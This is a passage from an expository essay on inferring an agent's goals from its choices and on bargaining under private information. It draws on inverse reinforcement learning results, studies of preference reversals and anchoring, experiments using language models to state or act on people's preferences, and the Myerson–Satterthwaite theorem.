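The last step is a conjecture. One argument for it comes from anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose our stallholder would really rather keep the book than take less than $8, but an old $5 sticker sways him. A full explanation of his behavior has to say how strongly stickers affect him and for which books. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a study of Allais's gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was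 rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

Even without the conjecture, however, we can see that simplicity is not enough. For any pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy and takes hardly any more code. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the length of a program depends on the programming language, since one could design a language that abbreviates the true explanation to a single character. Their result covers languages that can express operations like a minus sign briefly, which most people would expect of a reasonable language. They also argue that the result still holds if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the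 three degenerate pairs, but not others that split the complexity between the two.

### When a trading partner needs the true explanation

A customer who wants the book can offer $5 and take it home without knowing which of the three sellers she is dealing with. She can't work out what the sale means to the seller, but the theorem doesn't prevent the trade, because it assumes that the observer can already predict everything the agent does.

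In practice she has seen only a few sales, and has to guess how he will respond to something new, such as a swap for a book he could easily sell for $6. The explanation with no goals doesn't help, since it only lists what he does. The rational explanation suggests that he will accept. So does the anti-rational one, because reversing both the planner and the reward never changes a prediction. To predict his response, she needs an explanation that extends correctly to new cases, even if it is wrong about whether he is pleased.

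She does need to separate his goals from his mistakes if whatever causes the mistakes might change. A seller who values the book at $4.50 will go on accepting $5, but the seller who would rather have $8 may stop when the sticker falls off or a friend points out his mistake.

The true explanation matters much more to someone who wants to benefit the seller. At $5, the rational seller gains from the sale, the anti-rational seller loses, and the seller with no goals does neither. So she can't call the sale a Pareto improvement without assuming which kind of seller he is. If she bargains on his behalf, she should hold out for the highest price if he is rational and give the book away if he is anti-rational.

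Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such a helper might do. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the reward that it misses:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V*(R) is the most total reward that anyone could expect to earn under R and V(π, R) is what π can expect to earn. If R could be anything, then for every policy π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

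where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all policies π′ as well.

Suppose the helper can either sell the book or keep it, and rewards range from −1 to 1. Her regret is at most 2, which happens when she picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If she tosses a coin, her expected regret is at most 1. If she is more likely to pick one action, her expected regret will be above 1 when the seller's goals strongly favour the other. So however carefully she has watched him, she can't guarantee an expected regret below 1, which is half the worst possible regret.

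The distinction between goals and mistakes also matters when one party can influence the other. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. We could say that the advertisements gave these people new goals or made them act against the goals they already had. Both accounts fit the purchases, but the advertisements harmed these people by their own standards only if the second is right.

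### Shared assumptions and charity

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. For example, the assumption that stallholders generally want money rules out the anti-rational seller.

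Such assumptions are most reliable when the partner resembles the person making them. A customer knows from her own case that stickers can sway people and that nobody wants to be underpaid, but she has less evidence about a kind of partner she has never met.

She could also look at how the partner reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his behaviour that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could read the procedure she followed, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know that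 the part labelled "cards" represented the cards, which is harder to establish for a brain than for a program with helpful variable names.

Philosophers had a reply to this kind of problem well before inverse reinforcement learning. Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret a person unless we assume that most of his beliefs are true and coherent. David Lewis asked in 1974 how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man could work out what he believes and wants. Two of his principles were to attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the man's history (charity) and that make sense of his behaviour (rationalization). Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a similar strategy for prediction. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose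 behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires.

On these views, charity is part of what it means to attribute goals, so a man who always acts against a goal doesn't have it. The rational and anti-rational explanations of the seller therefore don't disagree about any hidden fact. The anti-rational one is the rational one with two minus signs, one on his goal and one on how he pursues it, much as Zynda's alternative to expected utility might be the same psychology in another notation. Someone who thinks that goals are real states inside the agent, which could in principle be wired to produce the opposite behavior, won't accept this.

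Charity helps less when we have to choose between sensible explanations. The seller who values his book at $4.50 and the one who wants $8 but has a weakness for stickers are both more charitable explanations than the anti-rational seller, but neither is clearly more charitable than the other. We can also be too charitable. If we assume that every choice makes sense, we will wrongly conclude that Alice prefers donuts.

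### Elliott's theorem for irrational agents

The usual representation theorems for expected utility avoid the problem by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017) shows how much of that assumption we can drop and still recover an agent's beliefs and utilities from its preferences.

His theorem requires the agent to maximize expected utility only over gambles with two outcomes. The agent may treat more complicated gambles in any way. Its degrees of belief also don't have to obey the laws of probability. For example, it could be 75% confident that it will rain and only 25% confident that it will rain or snow. The method, which goes back to Ramsey, has three stages. Suppose a collector prefers an atlas to a novel.

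1. Find an event she considers as likely as not. If she is indifferent between getting the atlas on heads and the novel on tails, and getting them the other way round, her confidence in heads is 1/2.
2. Use the coin to compare gaps in utility. Suppose she would rather toss it for the atlas on heads or a cookbook on tails than for the novel on heads or a dictionary on tails. Then the gap in utility between the atlas and the novel is larger than the gap between the dictionary and the cookbook.
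3. When enough such comparisons have fixed her utilities, use them to measure her confidence in other events. Let G be a gamble that yields the atlas if it rains and the novel otherwise. Her confidence in rain is

Cr(rain) = [U(G) − U(novel)] / [U(atlas) − U(novel)].

If G lies three quarters of the way up from the novel to the atlas, she is 75% confident that it will rain.

If her preferences satisfy Elliott's axioms, they determine her degrees of belief uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. One axiom requires all her gambles on rain to imply the same degree of belief in rain. Elliott considers this axiom the least plausible, and shows that without it her preferences determine her utilities just as precisely but limit her degree of belief only to a range. If she values one gamble on rain halfway between its prizes and another a quarter of the way from the worse prize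 to the better, the range is 1/4 to 1/2. If she also leaves some outcomes unranked, each outcome has a set of possible utilities.

Elliott's result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it is unique only given an assumption about the planner. An agent that minimized expected utility, with every utility reversed, would have the same preferences as the collector. Elliott's assumption is weaker than usual and limited to cases where it is most likely to be true. He thinks ordinary people come close to satisfying most of his axioms when they have time to think and aren't drunk or anxious. We also have to know in advance which events and outcomes the agent has attitudes towards, since we can't get these from the theorem.

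Leaving an agent's beliefs open makes some of its mistakes hard to locate. In the common ratio effect, people often prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If $40 is worth 1, $30 is worth 0.78 and nothing is worth 0, someone who treats the 80% chance as 75% and takes the other chances at face value maximizes expected utility, given her beliefs, with both choices. The first is right because 0.78 is more than 0.75, and the second because 0.2 is more than 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.195. From these choices alone, an observer can't tell whether she misjudges the odds or follows some other rule.

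### When the assumed planner is nearly right

Any practical method has to assume some planner, and that assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate worked out what an observer with unlimited data can learn under the standard assumptions, and how much error in those assumptions she can tolerate.

If the assumption of noisy rationality is correct, an agent that makes random mistakes reveals more about its preferences than a perfect one. Someone who always picks tea when offered tea, coffee and juice never shows whether she prefers coffee to juice. If she instead picks tea four times in seven, coffee twice and juice once, her choices reveal the whole ranking and the sizes of the gaps. Skalse and Abate prove that, under noisy rationality, all reward functions that fit an agent's policy rank every possible policy the same way, as long as the environment doesn't change. Under perfect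 rationality, those that fit have the same best policies but can rank the others differently.

This agreement can break down in a new environment. Suppose a shop sells mystery boxes, half of which contain a novel and half a cookbook, and a buyer will pay up to $6 for one. He might value each book at $6, or the novel at $12 and the cookbook at nothing, or the reverse. While the mix stays the same, the seller doesn't need to know which is true. But if 90% of the boxes contained a novel, a box would be worth $6 to him in the first case, $10.80 in the second and $1.20 in the third.

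Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the inferred reward function as wrong as possible. To see why, suppose the buyer had more extreme values, and would pay $1,000 for one kind of book and $988 to avoid the other. He would still pay $6 for a box. Once the share of novels rises from 50% to 51%, a box is worth about $26 to him if he loves novels and about minus $14 if he loves cookbooks. Nobody feels this way about cookbooks, so a shopkeeper with some common sense is much safer than the theorem suggests. But she is relying on what she already knows about people, not on anything she learned from his purchases.

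An observer who assumes noisy rationality can be mistaken about β and still get the agent's ranking of policies right. If she only wants to know which policies are best for the agent, the agent need only take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Alice doesn't meet this condition because she stops for a donut every evening. Assuming a perfect planner leaves no room for error of any kind. Under all the standard assumptions, even a slight mistake about the agent's discount factor can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This is troubling because people seem to discount hyperbolically, while the standard planners use a fixed discount factor.

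These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can produce a large one in the inferred reward, but they point out that the proof relies on agents that barely care about anything. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong planner caused large errors that shrank as the planner became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and suggest combining it with other kinds of evidence. The shopkeeper can safely use last week's sales to set next week's price for the same boxes. Before she changes the mix, she could sell a few novels and cookbooks separately, or ask her customers which they were hoping to find.

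## Asking an agent what it wants

The shopkeeper who sells mystery boxes for $6 can't tell from her sales whether a buyer likes novels, cookbooks or both. If he tells her that he only reads novels, she knows what to put in his next box. Statements can also cover options that have never come up and express things that a forced choice doesn't show, such as having no view on Burgundy versus port or regretting an earlier purchase. As Ellis and Huang point out, people can in principle state their preferences as precisely as they like, whereas a few choices usually fit many different preferences.

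An agent asked what it wants may be unable to put its preferences into words. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she hadn't thought to rule out. An agent may also have no settled preference until someone asks, in which case the question helps shape the answer. Or it may gain by misreporting its preferences. A woman who would pay $120 for a bicycle has a good reason to tell its owner that she can't go above $90.

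Experimenters can remove this motive with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The owner of a lottery ticket names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. She sells for the amount offered if it is at least as high as her price, and otherwise keeps the ticket. Suppose the ticket is worth $4 to her. If she asks for $5 and the offer is $4.50, she misses a sale that would have benefited her. If she asks for $3 and the offer is $3.50, she has to sell the ticket for less than it is worth to her. She can avoid both outcomes by naming $4.

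### Prices that contradict choices

Even people with no reason to lie can give contradictory answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets like this one.

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

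In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and they chose the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them priced the long shot higher. This pattern is called a preference reversal.

To see why no utility function can explain it, suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $3.90 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. If these are his true lowest prices, he is indifferent between each bet and its price. Since he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, transitivity implies that he prefers $3.90 to $6.

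Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain the results. They considered a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it by accident when choosing or pricing. No error rates fitted the data exactly, and the best-fitting version of the model predicts as many reversals in one direction as in the other. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

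Their explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but usually not by enough. Someone choosing can compare the two bets directly and has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the sizes of the prizes affected only the students' prices, and the sizes of the losses affected only their choices.

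Students in that experiment also named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would accept for it. Their prices for long shots averaged 4 cents below the average payoff, whereas students in the first experiment asked for $3.56 more than the average payoff. The bets were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the question, but reversals were also less common when students named buying prices.

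In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 14 students long instructions, let them reconsider each answer twice, and played the bets for money. The students named their prices under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure. Eleven still reversed at least once. Interviewers then tried to talk these students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the interviewer showed them a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

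In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, a student prices a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but always picks the safe bet over the long shot. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 401. She is 149 points ahead and has both bets again. The student sees the problem and considers lowering his price for the long shot to 399, but says he would only be doing it "to make myself look rational". At the end he still says he would be happier playing the safe bet.

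Economists resisted this at first. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method, but that Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. There is also evidence that reversals cost people less once they have set their prices in a series of auctions, so a price from someone who trades a good regularly probably deserves more trust than one named for the first time.

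These results are a problem for anyone who sets terms from quoted values. Suppose a broker acts for the student who quoted $3.90 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. She trades his safe bet and $2 of his money for the long shot. By his own prices, he has gained 10 cents. But if she had asked him to choose, he would have kept the safe bet even if the swap had been free. Nobody lied to her, and she can't tell from his answers whether she should have trusted his prices or his choice. She would do better to ask him about the swap itself than to work it out from two separate prices.

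### Values formed while answering

One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his view of what a bet was worth changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". He may not have had a price in mind until someone asked for one. Psychologists call preferences like this constructed, meaning that people work them out as they answer.

The best-known evidence that an irrelevant number can influence this process is the social security number experiment mentioned earlier, from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In it, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products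 at a price that depended on their answers.

Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Across the six products, the correlation between the students' numbers and their stated prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. They seemed to know which products they preferred, but not how much any product was worth to them.

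Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often start with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman considers anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 reasonable for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could say yes or no. But if she says yes, she will also pay $25 for the rare wine, and any prices she names later will have to fit her earlier answers.

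Her answers will therefore look orderly even though the first was arbitrary. If she remembers her earlier choices and tries to keep later ones transitive, she could pass a revealed preference test without having had the preferences it seems to reveal. If someone had asked her about $10 first, her answers might have been different but equally consistent.

The students may have known too little about the products to price them, so the researchers also tested something people could try in full first. They played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people at MIT, then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Then everyone named the payment they would need to listen to noises of various lengths. On average, those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40, and those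 who had heard no figure asked for about 44.

These effects have not replicated well for ordinary purchases. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same method and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchoring is robust in classic tasks of estimating facts, but that studies of preferences have had inconsistent results.

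*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large effect overall, even after correcting for publication bias. But it finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to answer carefully. The social security experiment met both conditions, so I wouldn't expect two digits to triple what most buyers will pay. Preference reversals are better evidence that the way we ask for a value affects the answer.

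The first number someone hears in a negotiation is rarely random, so a buyer may reasonably take a seller's asking price as a hint about quality or what other people pay. A seller who wants to know what a buyer thought before they met should therefore ask before naming a price.

Constructed preferences also make it harder to tell whether a trade has helped anyone. In *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Tom gets his friends to pay him for the chance to do his chore of whitewashing a fence. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec discuss the episode in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* and argue that if people don't reliably know what they like, we can't assume that voluntary trades make them better off. We said that the woman who bought the bicycle for $95 was $25 better off because she would have paid up to $120. If a different question would have led her to name $100, it's unclear whether she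 gained $25 or $5.

### Describing a preference in words

Ellis and Huang had an AI model predict 267 people's choices between lotteries from 13 earlier choices by each person. Their experiment also tested whether people can describe their preferences well enough for someone else to act on them. After the first 13 choices, each participant wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

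The researchers gave a participant's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and the written instructions to another copy. Both then predicted the 13 new choices. Some possible bonus payments depended on what the copies picked, so participants had a reason to write honest and useful instructions.

| What the model saw | New choices it predicted correctly |
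|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small but statistically significant. A model that knew nothing about the participant already got 65% right, so the instructions improved accuracy about two thirds as much as the choices did. Two informative choices were enough to match the instructions. Easy questions, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, were less useful because most people answer them the same way.

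The AI wrote its instructions from the same choices that participants could see while writing theirs. Since the AI's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, it must be possible to put most of the useful information into words. Participants wrote an average of 239 characters, compared with the AI's 1,546. They used words like "highest" and "chance" more often, while the AI referred more to expected value. Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. The difficulty was greatest for those who often showed Allais patterns. Among people who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well.

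The experiment probably favoured choices, because the new questions were variations on the old ones. Someone buying a sofa for a stranger would learn more from a sentence about sofas than from 13 choices between lotteries. Neither method could have come close to 100%, because four of the harder questions came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments, in which students often changed their answers when they saw a question again.

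Individual results also varied widely. The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang let each participant pick which copy would act for them in one of the possible bonus rounds. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate copy, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the copy they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A merchant therefore can't rely on a customer to tell her whether to go by his instructions or his past orders. If she has both, she can check which would have better predicted his last few orders.

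### Asking a language model what someone else wants

Some systems give a language model a short description of what a person wants, ask it for numbers such as the most that person would pay for an item, and fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any single utility function could fit such answers.

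They asked for values in two ways. One question was how much the person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. The other described two offers with their prices, and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the person not to mind which they got. If item x costs p and item y costs q, and U gives the value of each in dollars, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

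Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a slow flight that costs $220, and up to $420 for a fast one that costs $360. The slow flight would leave her $80 better off and the fast one $60, so the fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match the slow one. But suppose that when the model compares the flights directly, it estimates that the fast one could cost $15 more and still match the slow one. No pair of values for the two flights fits all three estimates. A program that uses the separate values will book the slow flight, and one that uses the direct comparison will book the fast one.

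Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, using nine descriptions of what a person wanted. They averaged the answers to each question to cancel out most of the random variation, and allowed each item to have any value. For five of the models, they could reject a single utility function for each of the nine descriptions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6, they could reject one for four of the descriptions.

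The best-fitting values typically differed from the average answers by 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19 to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions included some strange offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night, and Ford and colleagues caution against comparing the three categories. The two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers in 2 to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

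In a separate check, the researchers asked the models to price a large change, such as a bigger apartment, both directly and in small steps. For every model, the total from the steps was on average further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. An assistant that negotiates one small concession at a time could therefore agree to a package it would have rejected as a whole.

Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so we can't tell which answers were closer to what a person would want. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were inconsistent in much the same way, so a model that imitates people well might have to give inconsistent answers too. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever else they buy, which is doubtful for someone whose rent takes up most of their income. Still, a program that needs a utility function will get a different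 one depending on how it queries the model, even if the model and the description stay the same.

### Trade after a ten-minute interview

People can trade successfully even when no one has an accurate utility function for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel, and couldn't consult the people they represented.

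They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants later exchanged the actual goods. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

Ten minutes were enough partly because these trades required little information. The parties could use money, like the bicycle's buyer and seller, and the interviews included direct questions about the prices they had in mind. Those prices seem to have mattered more than negotiating style. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview.

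Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison, without exchanging any goods. In two of the four versions, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, which all the other agents used. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

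Participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four versions without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, a modest preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected. But like Ellis and Huang's participants, many people couldn't tell which agent had served them better.

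The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered. They spent money the company gave them and traded with colleagues they would meet again. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his coworkers to see him as a haggler. Anthropic acknowledges that the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment therefore can't show how well a short interview would work in a house sale or a business contract, or against strangers who try to trick an agent into revealing the most its client would pay.

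A completed deal also does not show that both sides gained. One agent bought its client a snowboard, and when he collected it, he found it was identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste accurately, but it probably should have asked whether he needed another snowboard.

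## Bargaining when each side's values are private

Some trades fail even though both parties know exactly what they want. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 for a bicycle and its owner would accept as little as $80, so a sale would give them $40 to share. If the buyer claims she can't go above $90, the owner claims he can't go below $95, and neither gives way, they lose the whole $40. Each still had a reason to exaggerate, because it gets them a better price if the deal goes through.

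We can isolate the losses caused by private values by assuming that both parties have consistent, stable preferences and that each is uncertain only about how much the object is worth to the other.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

No rules of bargaining can avoid the loss entirely, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. They considered a seller with one indivisible object and a single buyer, and made these assumptions:

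- Each party knows their own value for the object, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's.
- The two values are independent, and any value within each range is possible.
- The ranges overlap, so either party might value the object more.
- Both parties want to maximize their expected gain, measured in money.

The theorem is that no procedure can then meet all four of these requirements:

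1. Each party does best by reporting their value honestly if the other does too.
2. Neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
3. Nobody outside the trade puts in money.
4. The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, where people exaggerate, although the first requirement seems to exclude it. For any haggling game, we can imagine a mediator who asks each party for their value in confidence, works out how they would have haggled, and carries out the result. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could have gained by haggling differently in the original game. So if each party haggles as well as they can given how the other haggles, some honest procedure leads to the same trades. This is called the revelation principle.

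Trying to make the buyer honest shows why the requirements conflict. She understates her value to lower the price, so her report must not affect what she pays. A mediator could charge her the value the owner reports and pay the owner the value she reports. Her report then determines only whether she gets the bicycle, and if she is honest, she gets it exactly when it costs less than it is worth to her. The owner likewise has no reason to misreport. But she pays $80, the owner's value, and he receives $120, her value, so the mediator loses $40, the entire gain from the trade.

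*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains the theorem in a similar way. Each party needs a reward for being honest, and the size of the reward depends on how much they value the item. The Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure gets honest prices from the owners of lottery tickets because an experimenter pays them. Two people trading on their own can fund these rewards only from the gains from the trade.

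The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knows that the owner's value lies between $60 and $90 and the buyer's between $100 and $130, both will always accept a price of $95. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the ranges overlap but each side has only two possible values. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and both will then accept a price of 2. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade can also be possible if the parties' utility isn't linear in money. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, adds that the theorem can fail if the parties can trade any quantity of a good.

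### The cost in a standard case

Suppose the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100. The buyer values the object more than the seller does in half of all meetings, and in those meetings the difference averages 1/3. If they knew each other's values, their expected combined gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or $16.67 per meeting.

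Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any procedure that meets the first three requirements, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average when they trade. If they traded whenever it was worthwhile, the average difference would be only 1/3, so no such procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. To make all those trades possible, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per meeting, which is as much as the trades are worth.

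Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple bargaining game, now usually called a double auction. Each party submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone,

the seller asks for (2/3)s + 1/4;

the buyer offers (2/3)b + 1/12.

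A buyer who values the object at $90 therefore offers $68.33. If she offered a dollar more, she could also trade with sellers who ask for between $68.33 and $69.33, and would gain about $21.67 from each of them. But she would pay 50 cents more to every seller who asks for between $25, the lowest possible ask, and $68.33. These asks are all equally likely, and the second range is 43.33 times as wide as the first, so the extra payments (43.33 × $0.50, or about $21.67) cancel the gain. She therefore has no reason to raise her offer or, by the same argument, to lower it.

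The two formulas imply that the buyer and seller trade only if b is at least s + 1/4. A seller who values the object at $45 asks for $55, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $15. Trades happen in 9/32 of meetings and produce an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain per meeting is 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any other bargaining game has a higher expected gain in this case, as long as either party can refuse to take part.

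A much simpler procedure comes close. Someone posts a price of $50, and the buyer and seller trade if both accept. Kang and Vondrák (2019) analyze how well this works in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*. The seller accepts if his value is below $50 and the buyer accepts if hers is above it, so they trade in a quarter of meetings. In those trades, the seller's value averages $25 and the buyer's averages $75.

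| | When they trade | Share of meetings with a trade | Average gain per trade | Expected gains | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | b is above s | 50% | $33.33 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction | b is at least s + 1/4 | 28% | $50 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s is below 1/2 and b above it | 25% | $50 | 1/8 | 75% |

With the fixed price, neither party has to guess how the other will bid, because accepting a good price and rejecting a bad one is best whatever the other does. Each party reveals only whether their value is above or below $50. Private financial trading venues called dark pools often do something similar, using the midpoint of the prices on a public exchange.

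A seller who sets his own price will ask for more than a neutral party would. His best price is halfway between his own value and $100, so if the object is worth $40 to him, he asks for $70. The total expected gains are again 1/8, but he gets two thirds of them. Anyone who knows how he set the price can also work out his value from it.

### When the parties misjudge each other

The double auction does better than the fixed price only if both parties have roughly correct beliefs about each other's bidding. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, analyzes bargaining between people who instead start from a naive guess about how others will behave. Suppose each party thinks the other's offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. This is too optimistic, since sellers ask for more than they would accept and buyers offer less than they would pay. The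 buyer's best offer is then two-thirds of the buyer's value, and the seller's best ask is two-thirds of the seller's value plus about $33.33. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50, and their expected gains fall to about $8.33, half the maximum and well below what the fixed price achieves.

Mistaken beliefs can also increase the gains from trade. If each party expects the other to bargain this aggressively, both make more modest demands. They then trade when their values differ by about $17 or more, and the expected gains are about $15 per meeting, slightly more than the $14.06 in equilibrium. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that each party's beliefs about the other's strategy are correct.

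People seem to do fairly well in the double auction in the laboratory. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the gains from trade and bid roughly according to the linear equilibrium. Theory alone couldn't have predicted this, because the game has many other equilibria, some of them very inefficient.

### How much the parties can always save

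With other probabilities, private values can reduce the gains from trade by more than 16%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible procedure always secures at least half the gains that full information would allow. It also constructs cases where that procedure secures barely more than half, so no higher guarantee is possible. Previously, economists knew only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a general class of markets in which traders' values have several dimensions.

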